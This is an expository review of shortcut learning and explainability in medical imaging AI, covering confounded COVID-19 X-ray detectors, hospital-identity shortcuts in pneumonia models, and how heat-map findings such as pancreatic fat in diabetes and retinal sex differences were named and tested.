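In the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers built thousands of systems to detect the disease on chest X-rays and CT scans. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, investigated why the X-ray systems seemed so accurate. COVID-19 images were scarce, and developers had often taken all their positive X-rays from one dataset and all the negatives from another. Janizek calls this worst-case confounding, because a network can label every image correctly just by recognising which dataset it came from.

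Developers had mostly published instructions for making their models instead of the trained models, so the team built a representative network and then hundreds of variants of it. The networks still performed well on held-out images from the original datasets, but their accuracy fell by half on images from other hospital systems, according to the Allen School (2021), the computer science school where the team worked. Changing the network's architecture made little difference.

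The team then looked for the features behind the predictions. Some saliency maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted the corners of the image, the diaphragm or the laterality token, a marker that shows which side of the patient is which. The team also used generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. The audited networks usually assigned the altered images to the opposite class, so the alterations must have included something those networks relied on. However, a generator can change several things at once, so it is hard to tell which change mattered.

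The last test avoided this problem. The researchers swapped the written markers within pairs of X-rays, one positive and one negative. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays* reports that the models' performance depended on the markers. The lungs had not changed, so the markers must have influenced the predictions.

DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks on a second dataset, whose images all came from one region. They expected less confounding in this dataset, but the networks' performance dropped by a similar amount on outside images. Drawing patients from one region was evidently not enough to prevent the networks from learning shortcuts.

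A sensible-looking heat map doesn't rule out dataset bias. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux isolated the lungs in each X-ray, then classified the resulting image. Their heat maps highlighted areas that radiologists also considered important, but the performance gap between internal and external images still pointed to dataset bias.

### How much accuracy a hospital's identity can supply

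Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) measured how much a shortcut can contribute to a model's performance in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Radiologists' reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but 1.2% of the NIH images, partly because most Mount Sinai images came from inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department.

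A program could do well on the combined data without looking at the lungs, because about 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the images without pneumonia came from the NIH. Suppose a program scores every Mount Sinai image higher than every NIH image, and we randomly pair an image with pneumonia and one without. In 0.91 × 0.80 ≈ 73% of pairs, the pneumonia image is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH, so the program ranks them correctly. In another 25%, both images come from the same hospital, and the program ranks half of these pairs correctly by chance. Its AUROC is therefore about 0.73 + 0.25/2 ≈ 0.86, close to the 0.861 that Zech and colleagues measured.

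Their network, trained on images from both hospitals, had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the two combined, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. The team attributes the higher combined figure to the network adjusting its predictions to each hospital's pneumonia rate. On images from Indiana, where this adjustment didn't help, the AUROC was 0.815. This is still well above chance, so the network had also learned something about pneumonia.

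To test this explanation, the team built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall pneumonia rate was always 5%, and only its division between the hospitals varied:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC on new images from both | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
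| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on images from familiar hospitals and the worse they did on images from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, but the scores from the familiar hospitals alone indicate that the networks used the difference in pneumonia rates between hospitals.

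Another network, trained to identify the hospital where an X-ray was taken, was correct for more than 99.9% of Mount Sinai and NIH images. Its heat maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray. But when the team divided each image into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty, so cropping out the token would not have solved the problem. Differences in image processing or compression might explain why so many regions revealed the source.

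Even data from a single hospital contained such clues. A network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable X-rays at Mount Sinai came from the inpatient wards or the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers discovered only after looking through the images that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the archive stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed.

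### When asthma looked protective

A model can also mislead a scientist with an association that is not an artifact of data collection. In the mid-1990s, a US project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One model produced readable rules, including a rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

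The project had also trained neural networks, which predicted more accurately, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, and they could have corrected it. But they rejected the networks because they could not find other patterns of the same kind. For example, pregnant women might also have received extra care and therefore seemed to be low-risk.

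Caruana and colleagues later fitted a readable model to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, 11% of whom had died. It contained the asthma pattern and also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk. The team suspects that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. The model also lowered the predicted risk for patients with no recorded blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function. Doctors probably had not ordered the test for patients who looked well, so the missing value reflected the doctors' judgement.

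Unlike the COVID-19 markers, the asthma pattern correctly describes what happened to patients. A hospital that continued to give asthmatic patients intensive care could use the pattern to predict deaths. Arguably, asthma even caused some patients to survive, by getting them into intensive care. But it would be wrong to conclude that asthma protects the body against pneumonia, or that asthmatic patients can safely stay at home.

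### What testing at other hospitals can catch

External validation, or testing a model on data from sites that did not supply its training data, can reveal a shortcut whose link to the disease is weaker at the new site. Metal tokens and image compression vary between hospitals for reasons unrelated to disease, so a model that relies on them usually loses accuracy at other hospitals. A researcher who keeps only findings that replicate at many varied sites will discard most shortcuts of this kind.

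External validation cannot reveal a misleading feature whose link to the disease is the same everywhere. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, in which air escapes into the space around a lung and can make it collapse. Doctors treat it by inserting a chest tube, which is visible in many X-rays of the condition. Suppose that 60% of archived X-rays with pneumothorax show a tube, as do 2% of those without, and that these figures are similar at all hospitals. A network that detects only tubes would find 60% of cases with few false alarms, and so pass external validation. It would then miss nearly every new patient in an emergency department, because doctors there have not yet inserted a tube. The asthma pattern would pass for the same reason at any hospital that sends asthmatic patients to intensive care.

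A model can also fail at a new site without having used a shortcut. Hospitals may define a disease differently. Mount Sinai, for example, labelled an X-ray positive whenever the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. The same disease may look different on images from another scanner. A drop in accuracy is therefore a reason to look for a shortcut, but it doesn't prove that the model used one.

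### Shortcuts in medical foundation models

Many researchers now start with a foundation model, a large network already trained on a broad collection of images. They fit a small classifier to its outputs, called features, instead of training an entire network on their own scans. If these features contain information about the hospital, every classifier built on them could use it.

In *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, Rahbar (2026) tested three versions of a network on brain MRI scans of 546 people from six sites. One version had been trained on about 41,000 brain scans, another on CT scans, and the third was untrained, with random weights. Rahbar trained simple classifiers to predict the scanning site from each network's features, and scored them from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). The score was 0.948 for the version trained on brain scans and 0.956 for the untrained one. It was 0.95 when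 Rahbar used no network and simply shrank each scan to a block of 12 × 12 × 12 values. The same shrunken scans predicted sex with a score of only 0.33. Adjusting the features for age, sex and diagnosis barely affected the site score.

The site was therefore already obvious in the scans, and training had not put it into the features. The untrained network and the shrunken image are negative controls, tests in which the supposed explanation for a result cannot apply. If the result still appears, it must have another explanation. A similar control for a COVID-19 detector would blank out the lungs. If the detector still separated positive from negative X-rays, it would have to be using something outside the lungs.

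Foundation models for other kinds of images also encode where an image came from. Luu and Tuchinov (2026), in *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure*, cite de Jong and colleagues' study of ten models for pathology slides. All ten strongly encoded the medical centre, and the errors of classifiers built on them were associated with confounders shared by slides from the same centre.

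However, a model's features may contain information about the hospital that doesn't affect the diagnosis. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) stresses this distinction and describes an experiment by Zhang on UNI, a pathology model. When Zhang modified UNI's features to hide the hospital, the AUROC for identifying it fell from 0.948 to 0.579. The AUROC for detecting disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961, so the classifier had mostly relied on other information. The classifier may have lost a shortcut, or it may have lost real information about disease, because a hospital's identity can also be associated with how severe its patients' disease is.

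Luu and Tuchinov investigated why features fail on new data. They used 4,167 scans from 17 public brain MRI datasets and eight sets of features, six of them from pretrained neural networks. The task was to identify the type of MRI scan. Types differ in their settings, which make fluid or fat look bright or dark. Every feature set made the task easy within a single dataset, but most failed when the team trained a classifier on 16 datasets and tested it on the remaining one.

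Information about the dataset was the most obvious possible cause, but removing it with four standard methods never improved the results, and neither did subtracting each dataset's average features. The team found that the difference between scan types took a different form in each dataset. In a simplified example, one feature might separate two scan types in one dataset, while another feature separates them in the next. A classifier that relied on the first feature would fail on the second dataset, even though the scans contained the necessary information. The two foundation models trained broadly on several organs encoded the difference consistently enough to work on new datasets, while the two trained specifically on brains did no better than an untrained network.

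### Changing the image or the data collection

Once someone suspects a particular shortcut, they can test directly whether the model uses it by altering it in the image and leaving everything else unchanged, as in the marker swap. This tests only the model. A similar test of the disease would require altering the patient, and Boge and Mosig (2024) point out in *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine* that this is usually impossible for the features in a medical image.

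Researchers can also look for a suspected shortcut in the data before training a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one named property, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate positive from negative X-rays, the property is available as a shortcut. The method found both shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

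Better data collection can remove a shortcut that no one has identified. DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative cases. Balancing the training set helped in the pneumonia experiment, where the model performed about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals it was trained on. For this to work fully, the proportions must also match within each department and scanner. Even with perfect matching, chest tubes would remain a shortcut, because doctors insert them in response to the disease.

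### Can explanations reveal a shortcut no one suspects?

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations expose a shortcut that the user doesn't know about. They planted shortcuts in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. For example, they pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty and trained a network to estimate bone age. They counted a network as relying on the tag only if adding it to other X-rays changed the prediction to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time.

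When an X-ray contained the tag, the saliency maps of these networks highlighted it. The maps' similarity to an ideal map showing only the tag ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method (1 means identical). But the maps of networks that ignored the tag also had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61, so a user could easily have concluded that a sound model relied on the tag. When the planted shortcut was a blurred background, none of the methods revealed it reliably.

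A user who doesn't know about the tag may look only at X-rays without one. On those X-rays, for three of the four methods, the maps of the two kinds of network had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39, which the team classes as weak. The maps therefore differed, but a researcher with only one model has no sound version to compare it with, and the difference doesn't show that a hospital tag is the cause.

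The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend dog-breed classifiers for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Participants who had not been warned about shortcuts gave the faulty model a median of 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds tested, so the explanations made them more hesitant but did not lead them to reject it. Among participants who had been warned, only those using TCAV rejected the model, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user specifies in advance, so someone has to suspect the shortcut first.

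Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the similarity scores are hard to interpret. They replaced the human user with a classifier. For each planted shortcut, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not, using images of simple shapes. The classifier learned from the explanations of 140 of these networks, then judged whether the other 60 relied on the shortcut. From heat maps, it was right 72% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was often right even on images without the shortcut.

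The maps therefore contained information that people often could not see. However, the classifier had been trained on 70 faulty networks that used the same shortcut it had to detect, and a scientist with one model and an unknown shortcut has no such examples.

Examining many explanations together is more promising. Janizek remarks that a system may appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays, with problems becoming clear only over many images. A method called SpRAy groups similar attribution maps from many cases, so that a person can inspect a few typical patterns instead of thousands of maps. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) applied related methods to four medical tasks and published annotations of the shortcuts it found. Another approach compares the maps of a model that predicts a disease with those of a model that predicts sex or race. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space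 via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* reports that this comparison revealed that Alzheimer's classifiers used demographic cues that people could not see in the scans. This approach works only for characteristics that someone has recorded.

### New biology or an unfamiliar artefact

All these methods leave a person to judge whether the model is right for the wrong reasons. A model uses ink and the edge of a tumour in the same way, as pixel patterns that help predict the label, and an explanation computed from the model contains no further information about why they help. Oh and Jin argue that explanations in general cannot distinguish features that reflect how a disease works from coincidental patterns in the training data that help prediction. Adebayo and colleagues also say that deciding whether a signal is spurious ultimately takes domain expertise.

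Doctors could question the asthma rule because they already knew that asthma is dangerous for pneumonia patients. If the apparently protective feature had been a little-studied protein, they would have had no reason to object, and a laboratory might have spent years investigating it as a possible treatment.

This is a particular problem for discovery, because the scientist is looking for something that existing knowledge does not predict. Rejecting every unfamiliar feature would discard discoveries along with artefacts, and even a plausible feature may be a shortcut that happens to lie in a sensible part of the image. In a still puzzling case that Rahbar mentions, Gichoya and colleagues found that networks can recognise patients' self-reported race from X-rays and CT scans, even when the images are heavily degraded. The confounders the team measured did not explain this.

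Suppose the heat maps from a diabetes model highlight a faint texture around the islets of the pancreas. The texture could be an early effect of the disease, or it could come from the preservative used at whichever hospital treated more diabetic donors. Checking that the model is accurate, that the explanation is faithful to it and that retraining gives the same result would not distinguish between the two. A similar problem can arise with DNA models, because a laboratory assay can leave its own patterns in their training data.

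To tell whether diabetes or the preservative caused the texture, the researchers could compare diabetic and non-diabetic donors within each hospital, or split each donor's tissue between two laboratories that prepare it differently. If the texture depended on the donor and not the laboratory, the preservative could not explain it. The texture might still be an effect of diabetes drugs, so the researchers would also need to look at patients who had not yet started treatment.

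## The cycle from explanation to hypothesis to test in medical imaging

Once researchers have ruled out the obvious shortcuts, they still have to work out what a region highlighted in a heat map means and whether it is related to the disease. In medical imaging they do this in a cycle. They train and explain a model, name what the highlighted regions have in common, measure it, test the measurement on patients whose images were not used in the earlier steps, and then revise their hypothesis. If the measurement does not differ between patients with and without the disease, the researchers may have named the wrong property, measured the right one badly, or followed a chance pattern in the training data. They can return to the same heat maps and name another property, but it needs its own test on unused images.

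Many projects never reach the testing stage. *A Process-Centric Survey of AI for Scientific Discovery Through the EXHYTE Framework* (Hasib, Jo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 83 papers on a related use of AI, in which language models and software agents help with research. Fifty of the papers reached a hypothesis or research idea, and only 16 went on to test one.

### Heat maps give a location, not a description

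A heat map assigns one number to each pixel or patch. It doesn't record the properties that interest a biologist, such as texture, shape and size, because these belong to groups of pixels. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2024) distinguish the "where", which a heat map shows, from the "what", which it doesn't. For example, a network that responds to wide blood vessels and one that responds to winding ones could both produce maps that highlight the vessels.

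Knowing which part of an image a model relied on can tell an expert little, as studies of retinal photographs show. Neural networks can distinguish men's retinas from women's with an AUROC of up to 0.97, although ophthalmologists cannot do it at all. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, describe earlier attempts to find out what the networks were using. In the first such study, by Poplin and colleagues, heat maps highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, in 78% of the sampled images and the blood vessels in 71%. Later studies pointed to the same structures and to the macula, the area of sharpest vision.

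An ophthalmologist who reads these results still cannot sort retinal photographs by sex, because the results do not show whether the optic disc differs in size, outline, colour or the vessels that cross it. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026) describes the specific features as still elusive, even with heat maps.

### How confirmation bias enters

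A saliency map shows which regions of an image influenced the model's output, but not which features in those regions mattered, so a person has to interpret it. *Fairness of artificial intelligence in healthcare* identifies confirmation bias at this step, because people tend to favour interpretations that fit their existing beliefs. Suppose a highlighted patch of pancreas contains the edge of an islet, two fat cells and a strand of connective tissue. A researcher who suspects that fat causes diabetes will probably notice the fat cells, while a colleague who studies scarring will probably notice the strand. Both will feel that the model has confirmed their idea.

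In 2021, Ghassemi and colleagues made confirmation bias a central objection to explainable AI in health care. According to Oh, they argue that people draw overconfident conclusions from explanations that may be unreliable. Oh replies that human experts are just as prone to this bias when they explain their own judgements, and that the sciences have developed ways to manage it without giving up on expertise. This is a fair reply, but it only defends studies that use those safeguards.

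Blinding can help researchers check whether they have correctly named the feature a model highlights. They can mix the highlighted patches with low-scoring patches from the same slides, remove the diagnoses, and ask several pathologists to describe what they see. If "fat beside an islet" comes up equally often in both groups, the phrase describes pancreatic tissue in general, not what the model responds to. Blinding cannot guarantee a correct name, because pathologists with similar training may all overlook the same unfamiliar feature.

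A team can also write down the measurement, the expected direction of the difference and the statistical test before anyone looks at the test images. Otherwise, almost any result can be made to fit a loose name such as "fat". Diabetic tissue might contain more fat, fewer but larger deposits, or the same amount in a different place, and a team could present any of these as what the heat maps had suggested. Trying more measurements also raises the chance of a false positive. If a team tries 14 independent measurements and none truly differs between the groups, the chance that at least one will reach *p* < 0.05 is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%.

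### Why the test needs new patients

Fixing a hypothesis in advance does not help if it is then tested on the same patients it came from. Suppose a study has 100 donors, with 75 used for training and 25 held back. Suppose also that some tissue trait has nothing to do with the disease but, by chance, differs between sick and healthy training donors by 2.5 standard errors. Among 100 traits unrelated to the disease, the largest chance difference would typically be about that size. The network can learn the trait, a faithful heat map will then highlight it, and a pathologist can name it correctly.

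If the team then measures the trait in the 25 new donors, the expected difference is zero. If it measures the trait in all 100, the expected difference is 2.5 × √0.75 ≈ 2.2 standard errors, or a *p*-value of about 0.03. The test would usually appear to confirm a finding that is due entirely to chance. Good accuracy on the held-back donors protects only partly against this, because a network can predict well from real features while also using a few accidental ones, and the heat maps will show both.

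### The pancreas study

Klein and colleagues carried out every step of the cycle except the test on new patients. Their 100 donors, 35 of them with type 2 diabetes, had pancreatic surgery for tumours and other disorders at hospitals in Tübingen and Dresden. The team took tissue that looked healthy and prepared eight slides per donor. Six had a single stain each, for one of the following:

- insulin, which marks the beta cells of the islets
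- glucagon, which marks the alpha cells
- somatostatin, which marks the delta cells
- blood vessels
- fat cells
- axons, the long fibres of nerve cells.

The other two slides used fluorescent dyes to show several markers at once. One showed glucagon, somatostatin and the axon marker, and the other showed insulin, blood vessels and fat.

A network pretrained on ordinary photographs turned each slide patch, about 115 micrometres wide, into a list of numbers. A second network learned to weight the patches and combine them into a diabetes score. The team trained 15 versions on different groups of 60 donors from the 75 training donors, then averaged their predictions for the 25 test donors. Among the single stains, the axon marker gave the best AUROC, 0.895, compared with 0.842 for the three islet hormones. The best result overall was 0.956, from the fluorescent slides that showed alpha cells,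 delta cells and axons together.

To explain the best models, the team first used attention scores to find the patches with the most weight. It then scored individual pixels within those patches using Integrated Gradients, expected gradients and DeepLIFT. In the naming step, the researchers looked through the top patches and listed the recurring structures: islets, fat cells, connective tissue and axons. The paper does not mention blinding for this step.

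They drew rough lines on 44 of the 600 single-stain slides to label tissue types and trained another network to outline these tissues on every slide. They then used the outlines to compute the area and number of islets and of fat clusters, the area of connective tissue, and the average distance from an islet to the nearest fat cell.

Finally, they fitted regressions that adjusted for age, sex, body mass index (BMI), tumours and chronic pancreatitis, a long-lasting inflammation of the pancreas. One regression had diabetes as its outcome. Another had insulin secretion, estimated from fasting blood samples, and also adjusted for insulin therapy. All the coefficients are per standard deviation of the measurement:

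| Tissue measurement | Diabetes | *p* | Insulin secretion | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of islets | −0.237 | 0.216 | 0.028 | 0.442 |
| Number of islets | 0.088 | 0.404 | 0.069 | 0.043 |
| Area of fat clusters | 0.266 | 0.035 | 0.216 | <0.001 |
| Number of fat clusters | −0.401 | 0.011 | −0.189 | <0.001 |
| Distance from islets to fat | −0.633 | 0.007 | 0.053 | 0.184 |
| Area of connective tissue | 0.524 | <0.001 | −0.132 | <0.001 |

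Donors with diabetes tended to have more connective tissue, fewer but larger fat clusters, and islets closer to fat. Klein and colleagues suggest that fat cells release substances that harm nearby islets. If so, donors whose islets lie farther from fat should secrete more insulin. The coefficient for this relationship, 0.053, is positive, as predicted, but too small to distinguish from zero.

#### How far the regressions support the findings

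Oh describes these regressions as systematic validation, but they include all 100 donors, and the networks had trained on 75 of them. As in the example above, a chance difference among the training donors can therefore reappear in the test. Using only the 25 test donors would have avoided this, but 25 donors are too few to detect most real differences. Testing on a new group of donors would be better.

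The regressions also count each donor six times, because each of the 600 single-stain slides is a separate row. The model allows for differences between stains and between hospitals but not between donors. Klein and colleagues explain that they could not add a term for each donor, because a donor's diabetes status is the same in all six rows and the term would predict that status perfectly. They could instead have averaged each donor's measurements into one row, or computed standard errors that treat the donor as the unit.

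Six slides from one donor contain less information than slides from six donors, so the published *p*-values are probably too small. If a donor's six rows of data contained no more information than one, the standard errors should be √6 ≈ 2.4 times larger. The *p*-value for the distance between islets and fat would then rise from 0.007 to about 0.28, and the one for connective tissue from below 0.001 to about 0.08. This is a worst case for most of the measurements, which vary from slide to slide. But the team measured the distance on the insulin slides only, so each donor apparently has a single distance repeated in six rows.

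The fluorescent slides provide a rough check because they gave only one set of measurements per donor. In the regression using these slides, no tissue measurement was significantly associated with diabetes. Klein and colleagues attribute this to lower sensitivity, which is reasonable because the slides also had no usable measure of connective tissue. However, the results for age suggest that the number of rows per donor matters a great deal. The donors and their ages were the same in both regressions, and the coefficients for age were similar (0.741 and 0.832), but the *p*-value for age was 0.00000006 with six rows per donor and 0.012 with one.

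#### Flexible readings of the maps

The attention scores for fat show why a team should predict the direction of an effect in advance. Fat received more attention in donors without diabetes on the single-stain slides for fat cells, but the fat marker received more attention in donors with diabetes on the fluorescent slides. Klein and colleagues note the contrast, caution against comparing the two kinds of slide directly, and conclude that fat may play a critical role in the disease. They would presumably have concluded the same if the two results had agreed.

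Islet size is another uncertain finding. The abstract lists smaller islets among the traits of diabetic tissue, and a simple comparison of the two groups showed a difference. However, the difference was no longer significant after adjustment for age, BMI and the other measurements (*p* = 0.216).

The finding that alpha cells, delta cells and axons are more informative than beta cells attracted the most comment. It came from comparing the accuracy of models trained on different stains, not from an explanation. The difference between the two sets of fluorescent slides was significant (*p* < 0.001), but the test compared 15 training runs scored on the same 25 donors. It therefore indicates that the ranking did not depend on which training donors a run used, but cannot show that the ranking would hold for other patients.

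That ranking may be based on very few donors with diabetes. An AUROC is the share of donor pairs, each with one diabetic and one non-diabetic donor, that a model ranks correctly. The published values of 0.956, 0.895 and 0.842 match 109, 102 and 96 pairs out of 114, which suggests a test set of 6 donors with diabetes and 19 without (6 × 19 = 114). No other split of 25 donors fits all three values. If this inference is right, the best fluorescent model and the best single-stain model differ by seven correctly ranked pairs.

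The axon marker, a protein called tubulin beta 3, also occurs at low levels in islet cells, including beta cells, so slides without an insulin stain may still have contained information about beta cells, as Klein and colleagues acknowledge. They also give a technical reason for the difference in accuracy, which is that their best method averaged the information from all the stains at each location. Averaging works well when stains overlap, as glucagon and somatostatin do in the islets, but insulin, fat and blood vessels mostly occupy separate places.

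#### Which claims the study tested

The study tested whether connective tissue, fat clusters and the distance between islets and fat are associated with diabetes, but only in the same donors whose images had suggested these measurements. It did not test whether substances from fat cells damage islets, or whether changes in the nerve supply impair insulin secretion. Both are how-possibly explanations that need to be tested in experiments.

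Other studies make the role of fat more plausible. Klein and colleagues cite a Japanese study in which fat in the pancreas predicted later diabetes, though only in lean people, and earlier reports of scarring in diabetic pancreases. The distance from islets to fat has less support from other studies, so it would be the most useful measurement to repeat in new donors. The new donors would ideally include people without pancreatic disease, since everyone in Klein and colleagues' study needed surgery and the two groups differed in age, sex, BMI and hospital.

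Klein and colleagues became more careful in their wording over time. In the October 2024 preprint, they wrote that their approach "underpins key findings" about diabetic tissue, but in the published abstract they wrote of "refining several hypotheses."

### Three other ways to name and test a feature

Delavari and colleagues and Lang and colleagues handled the naming and testing steps differently, as did Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*:

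| | Delavari and colleagues | Lang and colleagues | Wulczyn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Retinal photographs | Retinas, outer eyes and chest X-rays | Slides of bowel tumours |
| Prediction | Sex | Eight targets, such as cataract and smoking | Death from the cancer |
| Material for naming | Visualisations of one network | Images with one attribute altered | Groups of similar patches |
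| Who named the features | The research team | A panel from several disciplines | Three pathologists |
| Test on separate images | 100 images, then 400 | Left to later studies | 1,239 cases and 738 cases |

#### Sex differences in the retina

Predicting a patient's sex is of little clinical interest, since doctors already know it. Delavari and colleagues chose it as a trial run because most medical imaging datasets record it, with balanced numbers of men and women, and because ophthalmologists cannot tell it from a retinal photograph. They trained a network on 4,746 photographs of healthy eyes, excluding diseased ones so that the network could not exploit differences in how often men and women have eye diseases.

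The team used the explanations for inspiration, not as evidence. They looked through visualisations of the network and wrote down 14 hypotheses, each naming a specific quantity that might differ between men and women. They deliberately set a low bar for including a hypothesis, because later tests would remove the errors. In 100 new photographs, nine of the 14 quantities differed significantly. The team then tested those nine in another 400 photographs, and five still differed significantly after correction for the number of tests. In men, the blood vessels were longer in total, had more branches and more branching points, and covered more of the upper outer part of the retina. The area around the optic disc was also darker.

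If all nine surviving hypotheses had been false, fewer than one would have been expected to pass the last stage by chance, even without the correction. The five that passed are not separate discoveries, however, because a longer network of vessels usually has more branches and branching points too. A study that had stopped after the first 100 photographs would have reported nine differences, including the four that failed the last stage.

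An earlier project started instead from what clinicians already measure. According to Delavari and colleagues, it tested about 40 quantities on one dataset without correcting for the number of tests, so about two could have reached significance by chance. Even so, it supports one of the five findings. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* summarises its results, which include higher green and blue intensities in women's retinas, consistent with the darker area Delavari and colleagues found in men. This agreement is useful because the 500 test photographs came from the same Vancouver hospital as about a third of the training images. Neither dataset recorded ethnicity, which could affect how dark a retina looks.

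Delavari and colleagues then taught the five features to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people without medical expertise. Both groups had performed at chance before the training. After a short session, they identified the sex correctly about 66% of the time, according to the Centre for Brain Health's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference*. People can therefore see and use the named features, which no one could do with the heat maps of the earlier studies.

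But 66% is far below what networks achieve. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, a network correctly predicted sex for 86.5% of photographs from its own dataset and 78.6% of those from another hospital. Many of the features that networks use have probably not yet been identified. A network may also ignore some of the five features, since it need not rely on every real difference between men and women.

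#### Altered images and an expert panel

Lang and colleagues tried to make it easier to name what a classifier uses by showing it to people directly. They trained a classifier for each of eight tasks, and then an image generator that had to reproduce both the original image and the classifier's output for it, which pushed the generator to represent the details the classifier uses. The generator represents each image as a long list of numbers. A program changed these numbers one at a time, recorded how much the classifier's prediction moved, and kept the numbers with the largest effect across many images. The team could then show the same eye or chest with one attribute made stronger or weaker.

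In ordinary counterfactual images, the most striking change can hide the others. Changing one attribute at a time prevents this, but a single number may still control two features that usually occur together.

For each task, a panel of machine-learning engineers, social scientists and a medical specialist examined the altered images. The specialist suggested what each attribute was, and the whole panel discussed why it might help the classifier. Some attributes were well-known signs, such as types of cataract and an enlarged heart, which indicated that the method could find real features. Others were unrelated to the biology of the disease. Underexposure of an X-ray raised the predicted chance of an abnormality, and eye make-up was associated with a prediction of low haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. One likely reason is that women wear more eye make-up than men and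 have lower haemoglobin on average. A doctor shown a heat map that highlighted the eyelid could easily have proposed a change in the skin or its blood vessels as the explanation.

The mixed panel partly addresses confirmation bias, since a social scientist may think of make-up or access to care where an ophthalmologist thinks of blood flow. The panel was not blinded, because its members had to discuss why each attribute would help with a particular prediction. The medical interpretation of each kind of image also came largely from one specialist.

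The panel's interpretations remain hypotheses, which Lang and colleagues say later studies would have to confirm or refute. They also say that the method cannot establish causes. For example, they report previously unknown differences between the retinas of men and women. Delavari and colleagues took the same question further by measuring their candidate differences in new images.

Newer generators produce more realistic images. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* (2025) reports that experts found its counterfactual images of the retina realistic. Realism makes an image easier to interpret, but a realistic counterfactual can still show a feature unrelated to the disease.

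#### The tumour adipose feature in colon cancer

Wulczyn and colleagues trained a network to predict from tumour slides which patients would die of colorectal cancer, using 3,652 cases from a hospital in Graz, Austria. All the patients had stage II or III disease, where doctors find it hard to judge who needs more intensive treatment. On 1,239 further cases and on 738 from later years, the network predicted death from the cancer within five years with AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.69. These AUROCs are modest, but the network added information to the features that pathologists already record, such as the tumour's depth and grade. Those features explained only 18% of the variation in the network's scores.

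To find out what explained the rest, the team used a second network, which measures how similar two images are, to sort small patches from the slides into 200 groups. They then calculated how much of each patient's tumour belonged to each group. Together the 200 amounts explained 73% of the variation in the risk scores in one set of cases and 80% in the other, and ten of the groups alone explained about 60%. These percentages directly measure how much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers, which few heat-map studies do.

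Three pathologists described sample patches from those ten groups. Naming the patterns was easier than with a heat map, because the pathologists could look for what many examples of the same pattern, from different patients, had in common. One group's patches had an average risk score of 2.76, while the next highest group scored 0.97. Its patches showed small clusters of poorly differentiated cancer cells (cells that no longer resemble normal bowel tissue) next to fat. The team called this the tumour adipose feature.

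The researchers then measured the feature in each case and used it alone to predict five-year survival. The AUROCs were 0.66 and 0.68, close to those of the full network. This was a fairer test than the one in the pancreas study because the survival records of the test cases were not used to choose the feature. The team chose it because it matched the network's scores, and the network was trained on other patients.

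The feature still predicted survival among patients whose tumours had all reached the same depth category. This is evidence against an obvious alternative explanation, that the feature merely shows how deep the tumour has grown, which pathologists already record. Depth could explain the feature because cancer that breaks through the muscle of the bowel wall reaches fat on the other side.

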